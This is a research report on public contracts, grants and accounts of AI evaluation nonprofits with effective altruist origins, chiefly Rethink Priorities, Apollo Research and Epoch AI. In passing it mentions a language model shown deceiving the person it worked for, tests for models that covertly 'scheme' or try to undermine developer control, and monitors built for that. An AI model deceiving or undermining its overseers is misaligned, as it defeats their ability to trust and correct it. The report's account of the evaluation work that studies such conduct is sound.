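# Government contracts and grants to AI evaluation and research nonprofits with effective altruist origins

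## The organisations, their first funders and the forms public money takes

Several nonprofits that test advanced AI systems, or study the harm such systems might do, started with donations from a small group of wealthy funders. Since 2023 the British and American governments and the European Commission have paid some of these nonprofits to test models, given them research grants and borrowed their staff. The announced sums can look large, but to judge whether the nonprofits now depend on them, a reader needs to know what kind of payment each one is, how much of it arrives and when, and how much other money the recipient has.

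### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Effective altruism is a movement, named in 2011, whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time or money. Some give to malaria prevention or campaigns against factory farming. Others concluded that the stakes are highest in catastrophes that could cripple or end civilisation, and they count AI among the possible causes. The movement's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had begun working on AI safety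 in 2015. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, its causes also include the effective altruism community.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has also funded a good deal of AI safety work, as did the FTX Future Fund until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Coefficient Giving's money no longer all comes from one couple. It directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

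Coefficient Giving justifies funding AI safety by arguing that frontier AI companies keep the rewards of moving fast while everyone else bears the risks, and that governments often leave such problems unaddressed. If so, a government that starts buying safety tests is addressing part of the problem, and a donor could reasonably move its money elsewhere. But a donor could also take a government contract as evidence that a grantee is good at its job, and give more. Accounts can show whether a donor gave more or less, but they don't usually show the reason.

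### Which organisations count

In this report, an organisation has effective altruist origins if its founding money came mainly from Open Philanthropy or other donors tied to the movement, whatever its staff believe now. The main cases are Rethink Priorities, a research group that also houses other projects; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI; METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete; FAR.AI, a technical research group in California; SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management; and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

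RAND, the American think tank, fails the test even though it has taken large grants from Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a US Army Air Forces project in the 1940s and relied on government contracts for decades before effective altruism began. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, developed around university laboratories and Canadian public funding. Commercial testing firms raise capital from investors and sell to any buyer. Counting any of these would increase the total of public money without showing whether a donor-built nonprofit has since found a second source of support.

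The rule excludes the AI work inside RAND, which both philanthropies and government fund, so it understates how far the two sets of funders overlap. An organisation that later becomes a company stays on the list, because the rule is based on its founding money.

### The three public buyers

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, as eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* recounts. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better matched a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons,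 cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute's purchases will probably reflect that focus.

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. It gives no period for the grant figure, which therefore can't be treated as an annual share of the £66 million. With that many staff, AISI can do much of its testing in-house, and outside suppliers compete for the rest.

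The American counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 3 June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would focus more on the potential of commercial systems while still evaluating their safety and vulnerabilities.

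The office's third and current name is the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page doesn't date the change, but it came after 16 June 2026, because an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that day, still used the name CAISI. The new initials were in use by 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment. An executive order of 29 September probably prompted the change. It told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that several agencies were still mixing the two terms in December. This report calls the office CAISI in every period.

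Its remit includes voluntary agreements with AI developers and with outside evaluators. These agreements may give each side access to the other's models or methods and need not involve payment, so a press release about one is not evidence of income.

The third buyer is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February. Under the decision, the office develops tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The decision also requires the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, to pay the office's operating costs. The office has had the power to enforce the AI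 Act's rules on companies that provide these models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office may not have enough staff for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A staff shortage would give the office a reason to buy outside help, but a small budget would limit how much it could buy.

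### Contracts, grants, subcontracts and secondments

The form public money takes matters to an organisation's finances, though news reports tend to call all of it "funding". The usual terms are roughly as follows, but individual agreements vary.

| Form | Who sets the work | Who owns the result | Overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing contract | The buyer, in a specification | Usually the buyer, or the supplier with a broad licence to the buyer | Inside the price, sometimes with a margin on top |
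| Research grant | The applicant, within the funder's call | Usually the recipient, often with a duty to publish | In part, at a flat or capped rate |
| Subcontract | The main contractor, within the buyer's specification | Whoever the main contract names; rights tend to pass up the chain | Whatever the main contractor will agree to |
| Secondment | The host | Usually the host | Seldom; the agreement may cover salary and little else |

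Overheads are costs such as rent, management, accounting and legal work that don't belong to any single project. Unlike a contractor, a grant recipient often can't build them into its price. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, adds a flat 25% to a project's direct costs, and Digital Europe adds 7%. If an organisation's actual overheads come to 30% of direct costs, a Digital Europe grant that covers all the direct costs still leaves it €23 short for every €100 of them. Most of these nonprofits would have to ask a donor for the difference, so a public grant can increase their need for philanthropy.

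An award notice names the winning bidder but may not mention a nonprofit subcontractor, even one that does a third of the work. The American record is better than most because USAspending, the federal government's public database of awards, also covers subawards, though it relies on the main contractors to report them.

A secondment is the temporary posting of one body's employee to another. When a nonprofit seconds someone to government, it receives public income if the government reimburses the salary. If the nonprofit keeps paying the salary itself, its donors are in effect subsidising the government. Its accounts then show a cost but no income, so working more closely with government can make the organisation appear to have less public money.

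Some of the organisations were not separate legal entities when they started. They worked under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds a project's money, employs its staff and signs its contracts, usually for a percentage fee. Apollo Research and Epoch AI both began this way under Rethink Priorities. The contracts are in the sponsor's name, and the income appears in the sponsor's accounts. Someone who searches an award database for the project will therefore find nothing, and may credit the sponsor with the project's work if they search for the sponsor instead.

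### Ceilings, obligations and payments

A contract can have three different dollar figures. The ceiling is the most the buyer may spend. The obligated amount is what the buyer has legally committed so far. Federal Spending Transparency's *Element*, part of the US government's data definitions, describes an obligation as "a legally binding agreement that will result in outlays". An outlay is a payment made to settle an obligation (Treasury Department, 2025).

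A contract's ceiling can be far higher than the amount the buyer finally spends. The buyer sets a ceiling so that it can order more work without running a new competition each time, and may include optional years that it never takes up. Under a framework contract, where the buyer settles terms now and places orders later, several suppliers may share one ceiling, and none can count on more than a small guaranteed minimum. An agency can also reduce an obligation after making it. *Federal award values and transactions*, from the documentation of the commercial contract tracker GovTribe, gives the example of an agency that commits $100 and later takes back $20. It explains that users should keep the negative entry because the correct figure is $80.

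In the United States, all three can be found on USAspending. Federal Spending Transparency (2015) records that the government's data standard separates an award's "current total value" from its "potential total value", which is the ceiling. USAspending dates each obligation to the day the government signed for it, regardless of when the work takes place. Money that an agency commits in September 2025 therefore counts towards federal fiscal year 2025, which ends that month, even if the supplier does all the work in 2026.

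British buyers publish contract values on two websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, and the value in a notice is normally a maximum. Departments such as DSIT publish their payments separately, in monthly lists of spending over £25,000. The EU publishes award notices in its procurement journal, Tenders Electronic Daily, and lists the sums it has committed to each recipient in its Financial Transparency System database. A commitment is similar to an American obligation and does not show that the money has been paid.

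### How to read the accounts

Award records show what a government agreed to pay. Calculating what share of an organisation's income that was requires the organisation's own accounts, which classify income more by type of transaction than by who paid.

Most sizeable American charities file Form 990, a public yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Line 1 of its statement of revenue is for contributions, including government grants on line 1e, and line 2 is for program service revenue, meaning fees for the organisation's work. Which line a government payment goes on depends on who benefits. A draft of the IRS's *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VIII through XI) Instructions* (2008) excluded from contributions any government payment for a service that primarily benefits the payer. The current form for smaller charities keeps the distinction, and its second line is titled "Program Service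 Revenue Including Government Fees and Contracts" in the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-EZ*.

A testing contract counts as fee income, because the agency is buying findings for its own use. The charity describes its fees by programme, so a line labelled "model evaluations" might combine $400,000 from an AI company and $200,000 from a government without naming either. A reader who sees a zero on line 1e may then wrongly conclude that the organisation had no public money. The zero may also be a reporting error. KLR's *mission Matters*, an accounting firm's newsletter, complains that far too many charities put government grants on line 2 when the money belongs on line 1e, though this is one firm's impression and not a count.

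Audited accounts, where an organisation publishes them, are usually more helpful. The notes may split revenue into donations, government grants and contract income, and often disclose when one or two payers supply a large part of it. American nonprofits that spend $1 million or more of federal awards in a year must also have a special audit that lists each award. British charities publish accounts with some breakdown of income. Small British companies have been able to file a balance sheet without an income statement, in which case the public can see what they own and owe but not what they earned.

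An organisation that keeps its books on a cash basis records a grant when the money arrives, while one that uses the accrual method may record a three-year grant in full in the first year. The 2008 draft accepted this accrual treatment for Form 990 without requiring it, and the IRS still lets the organisation's accounting method decide which year's column a grant goes in. Large philanthropic grants often run for several years, so this mostly distorts the donations figures.

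### The public share

The measure that allows comparison between organisations is the public share:

public share = government money received in a year ÷ total income in the same year

The numerator includes government contracts, grants and reimbursed salaries, as well as subcontract money that originally came from a government. It excludes unpaid access to models or computers unless the accounts put a value on it. The remaining income can include fees from AI companies and interest on savings as well as philanthropy.

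Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models wins a three-year government contract with a ceiling of $6 million. It also receives $5 million a year in ordinary donations and has a new $9 million foundation grant covering the same three years. The agency orders less work than the ceiling allows, and pays $300,000 in the first year, $600,000 in the second and $450,000 in the third.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three |
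|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government payments | $0.30m | $0.60m | $0.45m | $1.35m |
| Income, with the foundation grant all in year 1 | $14.30m | $5.60m | $5.45m | $25.35m |
| Public share | 2.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Income, with the foundation grant spread evenly | $8.30m | $8.60m | $8.45m | $25.35m |
| Public share | 3.6% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The agency spent less than a quarter of the $6 million it was allowed to, so the contract's ceiling overstates how much the nonprofit relied on public money. The ceiling equals 72% of the first year's $8.3 million of evenly spread income, which could suggest that the nonprofit now lived mostly on the state, but that figure compares three years of possible spending with one year of actual income. Spread over three years, the ceiling comes to $2 million a year. Added to $8 million from donors, that would make the public share 20%, but only if the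 agency spent the full amount.

The accounting method also affects the public share. Recording the whole foundation grant in year 1 makes the share appear to rise fivefold in year 2, from 2.1% to 10.7%, although government payments only doubled. Both methods give 5.3% over the three years combined, so where the accounts allow it, an average over several years is safer than a single year's figure.

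## Rethink Priorities and its British testing contracts

Rethink Priorities is a California research charity, founded in 2018, that works on animal welfare, global health, catastrophic risks and how to choose between these causes. Although testing AI models is not its main business, it has signed at least four contracts with DSIT since the start of 2024, worth up to £5.8 million in total, and three of the four are for AI evaluations.

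Part of the explanation may be that Rethink Priorities is a fiscal sponsor as well as a research group. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* for 2024 lists money held at the end of that year for eight sponsored projects, including Apollo Research and Epoch AI. A contract in the charity's name may therefore be for a sponsored project's work. The charity also owns a British company, Rethink Priorities UK, which it set up in 2023 to employ remote staff living in Britain. That company signed the largest of the four contracts.

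### Four contracts in eighteen months

| Start | Work | Value | Route | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2024 | Evaluation tasks | £155,011.76, later £232,517.64 | No competition | 29 March 2024 |
| 8 January 2024 | Forecasting AI developments and risks | £44,134, later £66,201 | No competition | 28 March 2024 |
| 3 December 2024 | Cyber evaluations | £545,000 | Call to approved suppliers | 30 September 2025 |
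| 1 July 2025 | Research and evaluations | £2.5 million estimate, £5 million total | 18 bids | Not published |

The first two contracts began about two months after the government launched AISI. The larger was for suites of evaluation tasks, which testers give an AI model to find out what it can do. DSIT's award notice, *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024), invoked a rule that lets a buyer skip competition for technical reasons. It asserted that only Rethink Priorities could supply the service but did not explain the technical reasons. The justification is thin but not absurd, since few groups anywhere were building such tests in January 2024.

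On 19 March 2024 DSIT extended both contracts, raising the evaluation contract from its February value of £155,011.76 to £232,517.64 (DSIT, 2024) and the forecasting contract from £44,134 to £66,201 (DSIT, 2024). Both increases are exactly 50%. The most likely reason is that DSIT was paying a monthly rate and extended the work from two months to three, although it published neither the rate nor the original end dates.

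The third contract was for "capture the flag" exercises, in which a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can check the answer. DSIT (2025) wanted exercises that isolated the individual skills an AI model would need for a cyber-attack. It also wanted them kept private, presumably so that the solutions would not enter the tested models' training data. DSIT bought the exercises through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers that departments can invite to bid. Bids closed on 22 August 2024. DSIT did not publish how many it received.

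The order form for this contract, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), contains a larger figure of £817,500, which is easy to mistake for the price. DSIT entered it as the estimated first-year charges, which are used to calculate how much either side could owe the other in damages. The figure is exactly 150% of £545,000. British government terms commonly cap liability at 150% of a year's charges, so an official may have typed the cap into the wrong box. Alternatively, £545,000 may have been the price of the first four months and £817,500 the price of all six. The award notice supports the first explanation, because DSIT published it after the contract's end date and still gave the total as £545,000.

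In the order form, DSIT agreed to accept $2 million of employers' liability insurance instead of its usual £5 million, and dropped its requirement for a financial guarantee. It kept weekly progress meetings, especially early in the project, and would treat two missed milestones in a month as a critical failure.

At its full value, the July 2025 contract is about nine times as large as the capture-the-flag contract. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), DSIT asked for research and evaluations to inform decisions about AI security risks and how to reduce them. "Autonomous capabilities" are what a model can do without a person directing each step. Rethink Priorities UK won against 17 other bidders. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value (wider benefits to society) for 10%.

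DSIT invited bids through the same supplier list instead of advertising a new contract to the whole market, which is why the form describes the award as made "without prior publication of a call for competition". There was still real competition, with 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized businesses. The change since early 2024 matters for judging whether public money could become a lasting source of support. A supplier that gets work because a new institute is in a hurry may lose it once the institute has time to compare bids, but Rethink Priorities won after DSIT had compared them.

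DSIT doesn't restrict this kind of work to nonprofits. In September 2024 it gave a commercial firm, Pattern Labs, £459,000 to plan and design cyber evaluations over nine months, a contract about the same size as the capture-the-flag one (DSIT, 2024). Rethink Priorities will probably have to compete with such firms each time a contract ends.

### The break clause

The British government's financial year ends on 31 March. The December 2024 contract ran past that date, and DSIT had not yet confirmed its budget for the following year.

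DSIT dated the order form 19 September 2024 and set an initial period of four months, which would have ended in January if work had started that day. What DSIT called "unforeseen delays in contracting" pushed the start to 3 December, and the two sides signed on 12 December. The initial period now ended on 3 April 2025, and a further two months took the order's expiry to 3 June. Because of the later dates, DSIT added a clause allowing either side to end the contract on 31 March, with one month's notice from 28 February.

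If the work was spread evenly over the six months, about 35% of it, worth roughly £190,000, fell after 31 March. Until the end of February, Rethink Priorities and its subcontractor could not know whether DSIT would pay for that part, yet they had to keep people available to do it. A large consultancy would move the staff to another client, but a charity is more likely to need savings, which mostly come from donors.

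Rethink Priorities could afford the risk by then. It ended 2024 with $4.7 million in net assets that donors had not restricted to particular purposes. A year earlier it had less than $1 million, and a £190,000 loss would have used up about a quarter of that. To this extent, donors' money made it easier for the charity to take on government work.

Neither side appears to have used the clause. DSIT's later award notice lists an end date of 30 September 2025, almost four months after the order form's expiry date, which suggests an extension.

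### Who did the work and what DSIT paid

None of the four award notices names a team. The subjects of the first two fit two sponsored projects fairly well, since Apollo Research tests models and Epoch AI studies trends in AI. But Rethink Priorities also had its own AI governance researchers, so the match does not prove that either project did the work. For the capture-the-flag work, DSIT named Crystal Peak as a key subcontractor and blacked out the names of the key staff. It did not publish Crystal Peak's share of the £545,000, so how much Rethink Priorities kept is unknown. For the £5 million contract, there is no public indication whether the charity's own researchers, a sponsored project or a subcontractor does most of the work.

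The length of that contract is also unknown, because DSIT gave the date of signature, 1 July 2025, but no end date. DSIT did not explain why the £5 million total is double the initial estimate. It may have enlarged the job after planning it, or it may have planned £2.5 million of work and left room for another £2.5 million, although it stated on the form that the contract did not include options. The £5 million is best treated as a contract ceiling.

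The notices don't show how much DSIT has paid, but its monthly spending files list the date, supplier and amount of each payment over £25,000. Adding up the entries for Rethink Priorities and its British company would give an approximate total paid under the four contracts, excluding any smaller invoices.

Clerical errors make the contracts harder to find. In the capture-the-flag notice, DSIT misspelled the supplier's name as "Rethinks Priorities" and filed the purchase under surveillance systems. In all three notices on Contracts Finder, it answered "no" to whether the supplier was a voluntary, community or social enterprise, the government's category for charities and similar bodies. Anyone who used that answer to count AISI's spending on nonprofits would miss all three contracts.

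Rethink Priorities or its projects could also have received public money through an intermediary. DSIT hired Smarter Society, for £2.3 million, to administer AISI's fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The contract notice doesn't list the groups that the fund paid. There is no evidence that Rethink Priorities was one of them, but looking only at its own contracts wouldn't show whether it was.

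The July 2025 contract is the latest known award from DSIT to Rethink Priorities. There may be a newer, unpublished one, since DSIT took ten months to publish the capture-the-flag notice.

### The 2024 accounts

Rethink Priorities' audited accounts cover the charity, its British company and the sponsored projects whose money it controls.

| Income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $18.97m | $18.02m |
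| Program fees | $1.69m | $1.91m |
| Bank interest | $0.23m | $0.64m |
| Other | under $0.01m | $0.03m |
| Total | $20.90m | $20.60m |

Contributions made up 87.5% of Rethink Priorities' income in 2024, and program fees, which would include any testing contract, made up 9.3%. Government contracts brought in less than that 9.3%, because Rethink Priorities explains that the fees include charges to various nonprofits, mainly for research. Any government grant would be counted under contributions and would come on top of the contract income. The accounts don't break contributions down by donor. They describe most of the charity's funding only as contributions from foundations and individuals.

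The cash figures give a lower limit of 4.5%, since all customers together paid $1.22 million of the $26.8 million that the charity took in during 2024. Fees exceeded cash because Rethink Priorities records a fee when it finishes the work. It began the year with $705,000 that customers had paid in advance and ended it with $176,000, so some of the 2024 fees were for work that customers had paid for in 2023. Customers also owed it $164,000 more at the end of the year than at the start.

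The known contracts lower the estimate further. At about $1.30 to the pound, the two contracts from early 2024 were worth about $390,000 after their extensions, or 1.9% of the year's income. Adding a proportionate share of the capture-the-flag contract for December raises this to 2.4%. Rethink Priorities earned more that year from interest on its bank balances than from the British government. On these figures, the government share of its 2024 income was probably around 2%, unless money came through the evaluation fund or from another government.

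Rethink Priorities' fee income grew by $216,000 between 2023 and 2024, which is less than the value of the two British contracts. If it recorded both contracts in full in 2024, its fees from other customers must have fallen.

At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities expected only about $445,000 in 2025 from all the contracts it had already signed. The capture-the-flag contract alone was worth around $710,000, so the estimate can't have included all of it. The charity may have left out the work after the break date, or DSIT may have paid for some work in advance.

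### What the 2025 contract could add

The effect of the July 2025 contract depends on how much DSIT spends and how fast. The table below spreads the initial estimate and the full value over one, two and three years, and adds each annual amount to $20.2 million of other income, the 2024 total excluding income from the two British jobs.

| Length | £2.5 million spent | Public share | £5 million spent | Public share |
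|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $3.25m a year | 13.9% | $6.50m a year | 24.3% |
| Two years | $1.63m a year | 7.4% | $3.25m a year | 13.9% |
| Three years | $1.08m a year | 5.1% | $2.17m a year | 9.7% |

The estimated share ranges from 5% to 24%. It would reach 24% only if DSIT spent the whole £5 million in twelve months, giving one supplier about a thirteenth of AISI's annual funding. Spending it over two or three years seems more plausible for a research partnership, and would put the share between 5% and 14%. Even 5% is more than double the estimate for 2024.

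Only six months of the contract fall in 2025, but so does most of the capture-the-flag work. If DSIT spends the full £5 million evenly over two years, the contracts together would account for about 10% of Rethink Priorities' 2025 income. Some of that could be recorded in 2026 instead, because the charity records fees on completion.

Its audited 2025 accounts would narrow the range, but they do not appear to be public as of early December 2026. The auditors signed the 2023 accounts in November 2024 and the 2024 accounts in August 2025, so the 2025 accounts should be due. The British company's own filing may not include an income statement.

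The sponsored projects complicate all these percentages. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) puts the charity's core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million, little more than a third of what the whole organisation spent in 2024. If the charity's own researchers did all the work on a two-year, £5 million contract, and the core budget excluded that work, the contract's annual value would be about 30% of that value and the core budget combined. If a sponsored project did the work instead, the core organisation might keep only an administrative fee, and its researchers would depend on donors as much as before.

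Contract income could still help with general running costs. Management and administration made up 19% of Rethink Priorities' spending in 2024. If the same share of its price to DSIT went to those costs, they would account for nearly £1 million of the full £5 million. The price breakdown is not public, and a bidder competing on price has a reason to charge less for overheads.

The contract can't pay for most of Rethink Priorities' other research. The charity told donors that four departments could use a total of $6.3 million more in 2026 for work on animal welfare, global health, surveys and comparing causes, including research into whether AI systems could be conscious. It particularly asked for unrestricted gifts because donors had tied most of its existing funding to specific projects or causes. The British contract, which the appeal didn't list among the year's highlights, is also restricted.

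## Apollo Research and Epoch AI: government work beside income from companies

Apollo Research and Epoch AI were sponsored projects of Rethink Priorities when the British government began buying AI evaluations. Both have since left, and both sell work to AI companies as well as governments. Neither discloses what individual clients pay, but Epoch AI publishes its large donations, so readers can estimate its other income.

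### Apollo's early money

Apollo tests whether AI models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for its start-up costs in June 2023, according to *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records a second grant, of $2,178,700, in May 2024, bringing the total to about $3.7 million.

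At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo demonstrated that a language model under pressure could deceive the person it was working for. AISI later hired Apollo to build tests of models' capacity for deception, according to Apollo's review of its first year (Apollo Research, 2024). By the time of that review, Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and signed two commercial contracts. It didn't name the customer for the second contract, though it had also looked for weaknesses in an OpenAI service that lets customers retrain a model.

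The AISI job may well be the £232,518 contract for evaluation tasks that Rethink Priorities signed in January 2024, since the subject and timing fit. If so, it was worth about $300,000, or 8% of the two Open Philanthropy grants combined.

A contract of that size would not have solved Apollo's money problems. In its first year, some candidates took jobs in industry because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or match their salary expectations. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) described commercial income from governments and frontier AI companies, again without giving amounts. But the organisation had only enough money for about nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure sums. Its leaders were still spending much of their time on fundraising.

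### Apollo becomes a company

In late 2024 Apollo planned to leave its fiscal sponsor early the next year, apparently to become an independent charity. A new body, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had gained nonprofit status in the United States. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was instead spinning off from the sponsor into a public benefit corporation.

A public benefit corporation is a company that can pay profits to its shareholders. Its charter names a public benefit, which its directors must balance against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. In general only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so it matters who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same legal form. A public benefit corporation doesn't file Form 990, so outsiders will probably learn less about Apollo's income from now on.

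Apollo's main reason was fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. It expects frontier AI safety to become a large market. A charity can sell services, but it can't raise money for growth by selling shares before that revenue arrives. The fundraising trouble of the previous two years probably mattered too, although Apollo didn't list it. Apollo said it planned to sell to companies that build or use advanced AI agents, and later to a broader market, but it didn't mention governments as buyers.

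The venture capital firm 50Y led the seed round, an early sale of shares. Nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but it did not say how much it raised. This money is capital, not income, so it would not count in the public share. It can replace donations for a time, but eventually income from customers has to cover the costs.

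To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. It will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was already an official Apollo adviser in April 2024. He can raise objections on the board, but the other two directors could presumably outvote him on most matters.

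The company also needed the methods and software that Apollo had developed as a nonprofit, largely with donors' money. American charities may not transfer assets to private owners for less than they are worth. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo published neither the price nor the firm's name. The sale gave the nonprofit money to spend on its original purpose, but if the valuation was too low, donors in effect subsidised the shareholders. Apollo intends the nonprofit's remaining funds to support work such as building the field of evaluations and studying how people could lose control of AI systems.

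Apollo said donors would continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research after the change. These activities have the fewest obvious customers, since there is no market for papers on how to regulate AI companies like the one for monitoring tools sold to software firms. American foundations can fund charitable work at a company, but they have to supervise how it spends the grant.

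Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described its first product, Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and can block harmful actions. In the same update, Apollo announced an office in Washington, citing much greater interest from the US government. The office's job is to inform officials and develop policy, so the government's interest isn't evidence of federal income.

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

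Epoch AI remained a nonprofit when it left Rethink Priorities in early 2025, becoming an independent 501(c)(3), the main American tax category for charities. Epoch AI says in *Funders*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving has awarded it $47.8 million since June 2022, about 96% of the total for listed donations with published amounts.

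Epoch AI also lists its paid work, though the list may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Of the 17 jobs listed, 11 were for companies, three for public bodies and three for nonprofit or academic groups. The three jobs for public bodies were consultations for DSIT and the EU AI Office, and an analysis of AI chips for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder of high-risk research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each commissioned three jobs. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and Google DeepMind paid for evaluations and a report on how far AI could advance by 2030. Other clients include xAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Bridgewater.

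These jobs are listed without prices, but the donations allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40% more than the year before, which implies about $7.4 million in 2024. Subtracting the listed donations leaves client fees, small gifts and one Schmidt Sciences grant whose size Epoch AI doesn't state.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
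|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $7.4m | $10.3m | $17.7m |
| Listed donations | $4.2m | $10.0m | $14.2m |
| Remainder | $3.1m | $0.3m | $3.5m |
| Remainder as a share of money raised | 43% | 3% | 20% |

Epoch AI completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, including a new tier of FrontierMath with 50 research-level problems, so its client income is unlikely to have collapsed that year. The swing probably comes from the timing of grants, which makes the two-year figure more useful. That figure suggests that clients of all kinds supplied roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's money, though it could be too high or too low.

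The public bodies' share must be much smaller. If every listed job had cost the same, they would have paid for about 18% of the client work, equal to 3–4% of the money raised. Their real share is probably lower, because a few consultations should cost much less than a benchmark that professors spend months writing.

Commercial work has not made Epoch AI less dependent on its main donor, Coefficient Giving. In January 2026 Epoch AI was trying to raise $3 million and said it could use another $10 million to expand. In October Coefficient Giving awarded it $22.7 million, more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. Epoch AI doesn't say how many years the grant covers, but even if spread over four, the yearly amount would be several times its estimated annual income from clients.

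### Whether companies now pay more than governments

Companies are almost certainly a larger secondary source of income for Epoch AI than the state is. The same is probably true of Apollo Research, though the evidence is less direct. Apollo says in *About Apollo* that it ran evaluations for all the major AI labs in 2025, and its policy is generally to charge for such work. In November 2026, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. If OpenAI pays market rates for those two person-years of specialist labour, this one project could easily bring in more than the British contract of early 2024.

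Companies also have more reason than governments to keep buying, because they release new models every few months, want outside tests of many of them, and can hire a tester without holding a competition. Either organisation could still have large government contracts it hasn't disclosed, but Apollo would have had an obvious reason to mention such demand when it explained why it was becoming a company.

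### Taking money from the companies under test

Commercial income can help protect a nonprofit that relies on one donor. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would lose most of its money, and paying clients would give it time to adjust. Fees can also cover overheads that grants leave out. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. Reliance on a donor can also create pressure. Coefficient Giving uses Epoch AI's reports to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, which affects its grantmaking, so Epoch AI's main funder also has a stake in its conclusions.

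The objection to taking companies' money is that a tester may go easy on a company it hopes will hire it again. Without falsifying anything, it could choose a less awkward question or describe a bad result in milder terms, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. METR avoids this by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

Apollo Research believes evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for fair market value, at least until the field develops better arrangements. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules deal well with bribery and personal shareholdings,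 but they don't remove the incentive to win repeat business, which is the more likely problem.

Apollo's rule on grants also has a gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. Apollo's grant was to build monitors for scheming. The forum is the leading AI companies' industry body, and some of those companies helped finance the fund. The fund pools their money with philanthropists' donations, so the grant may comply with the rule even though some of the money came from companies whose models Apollo tests.

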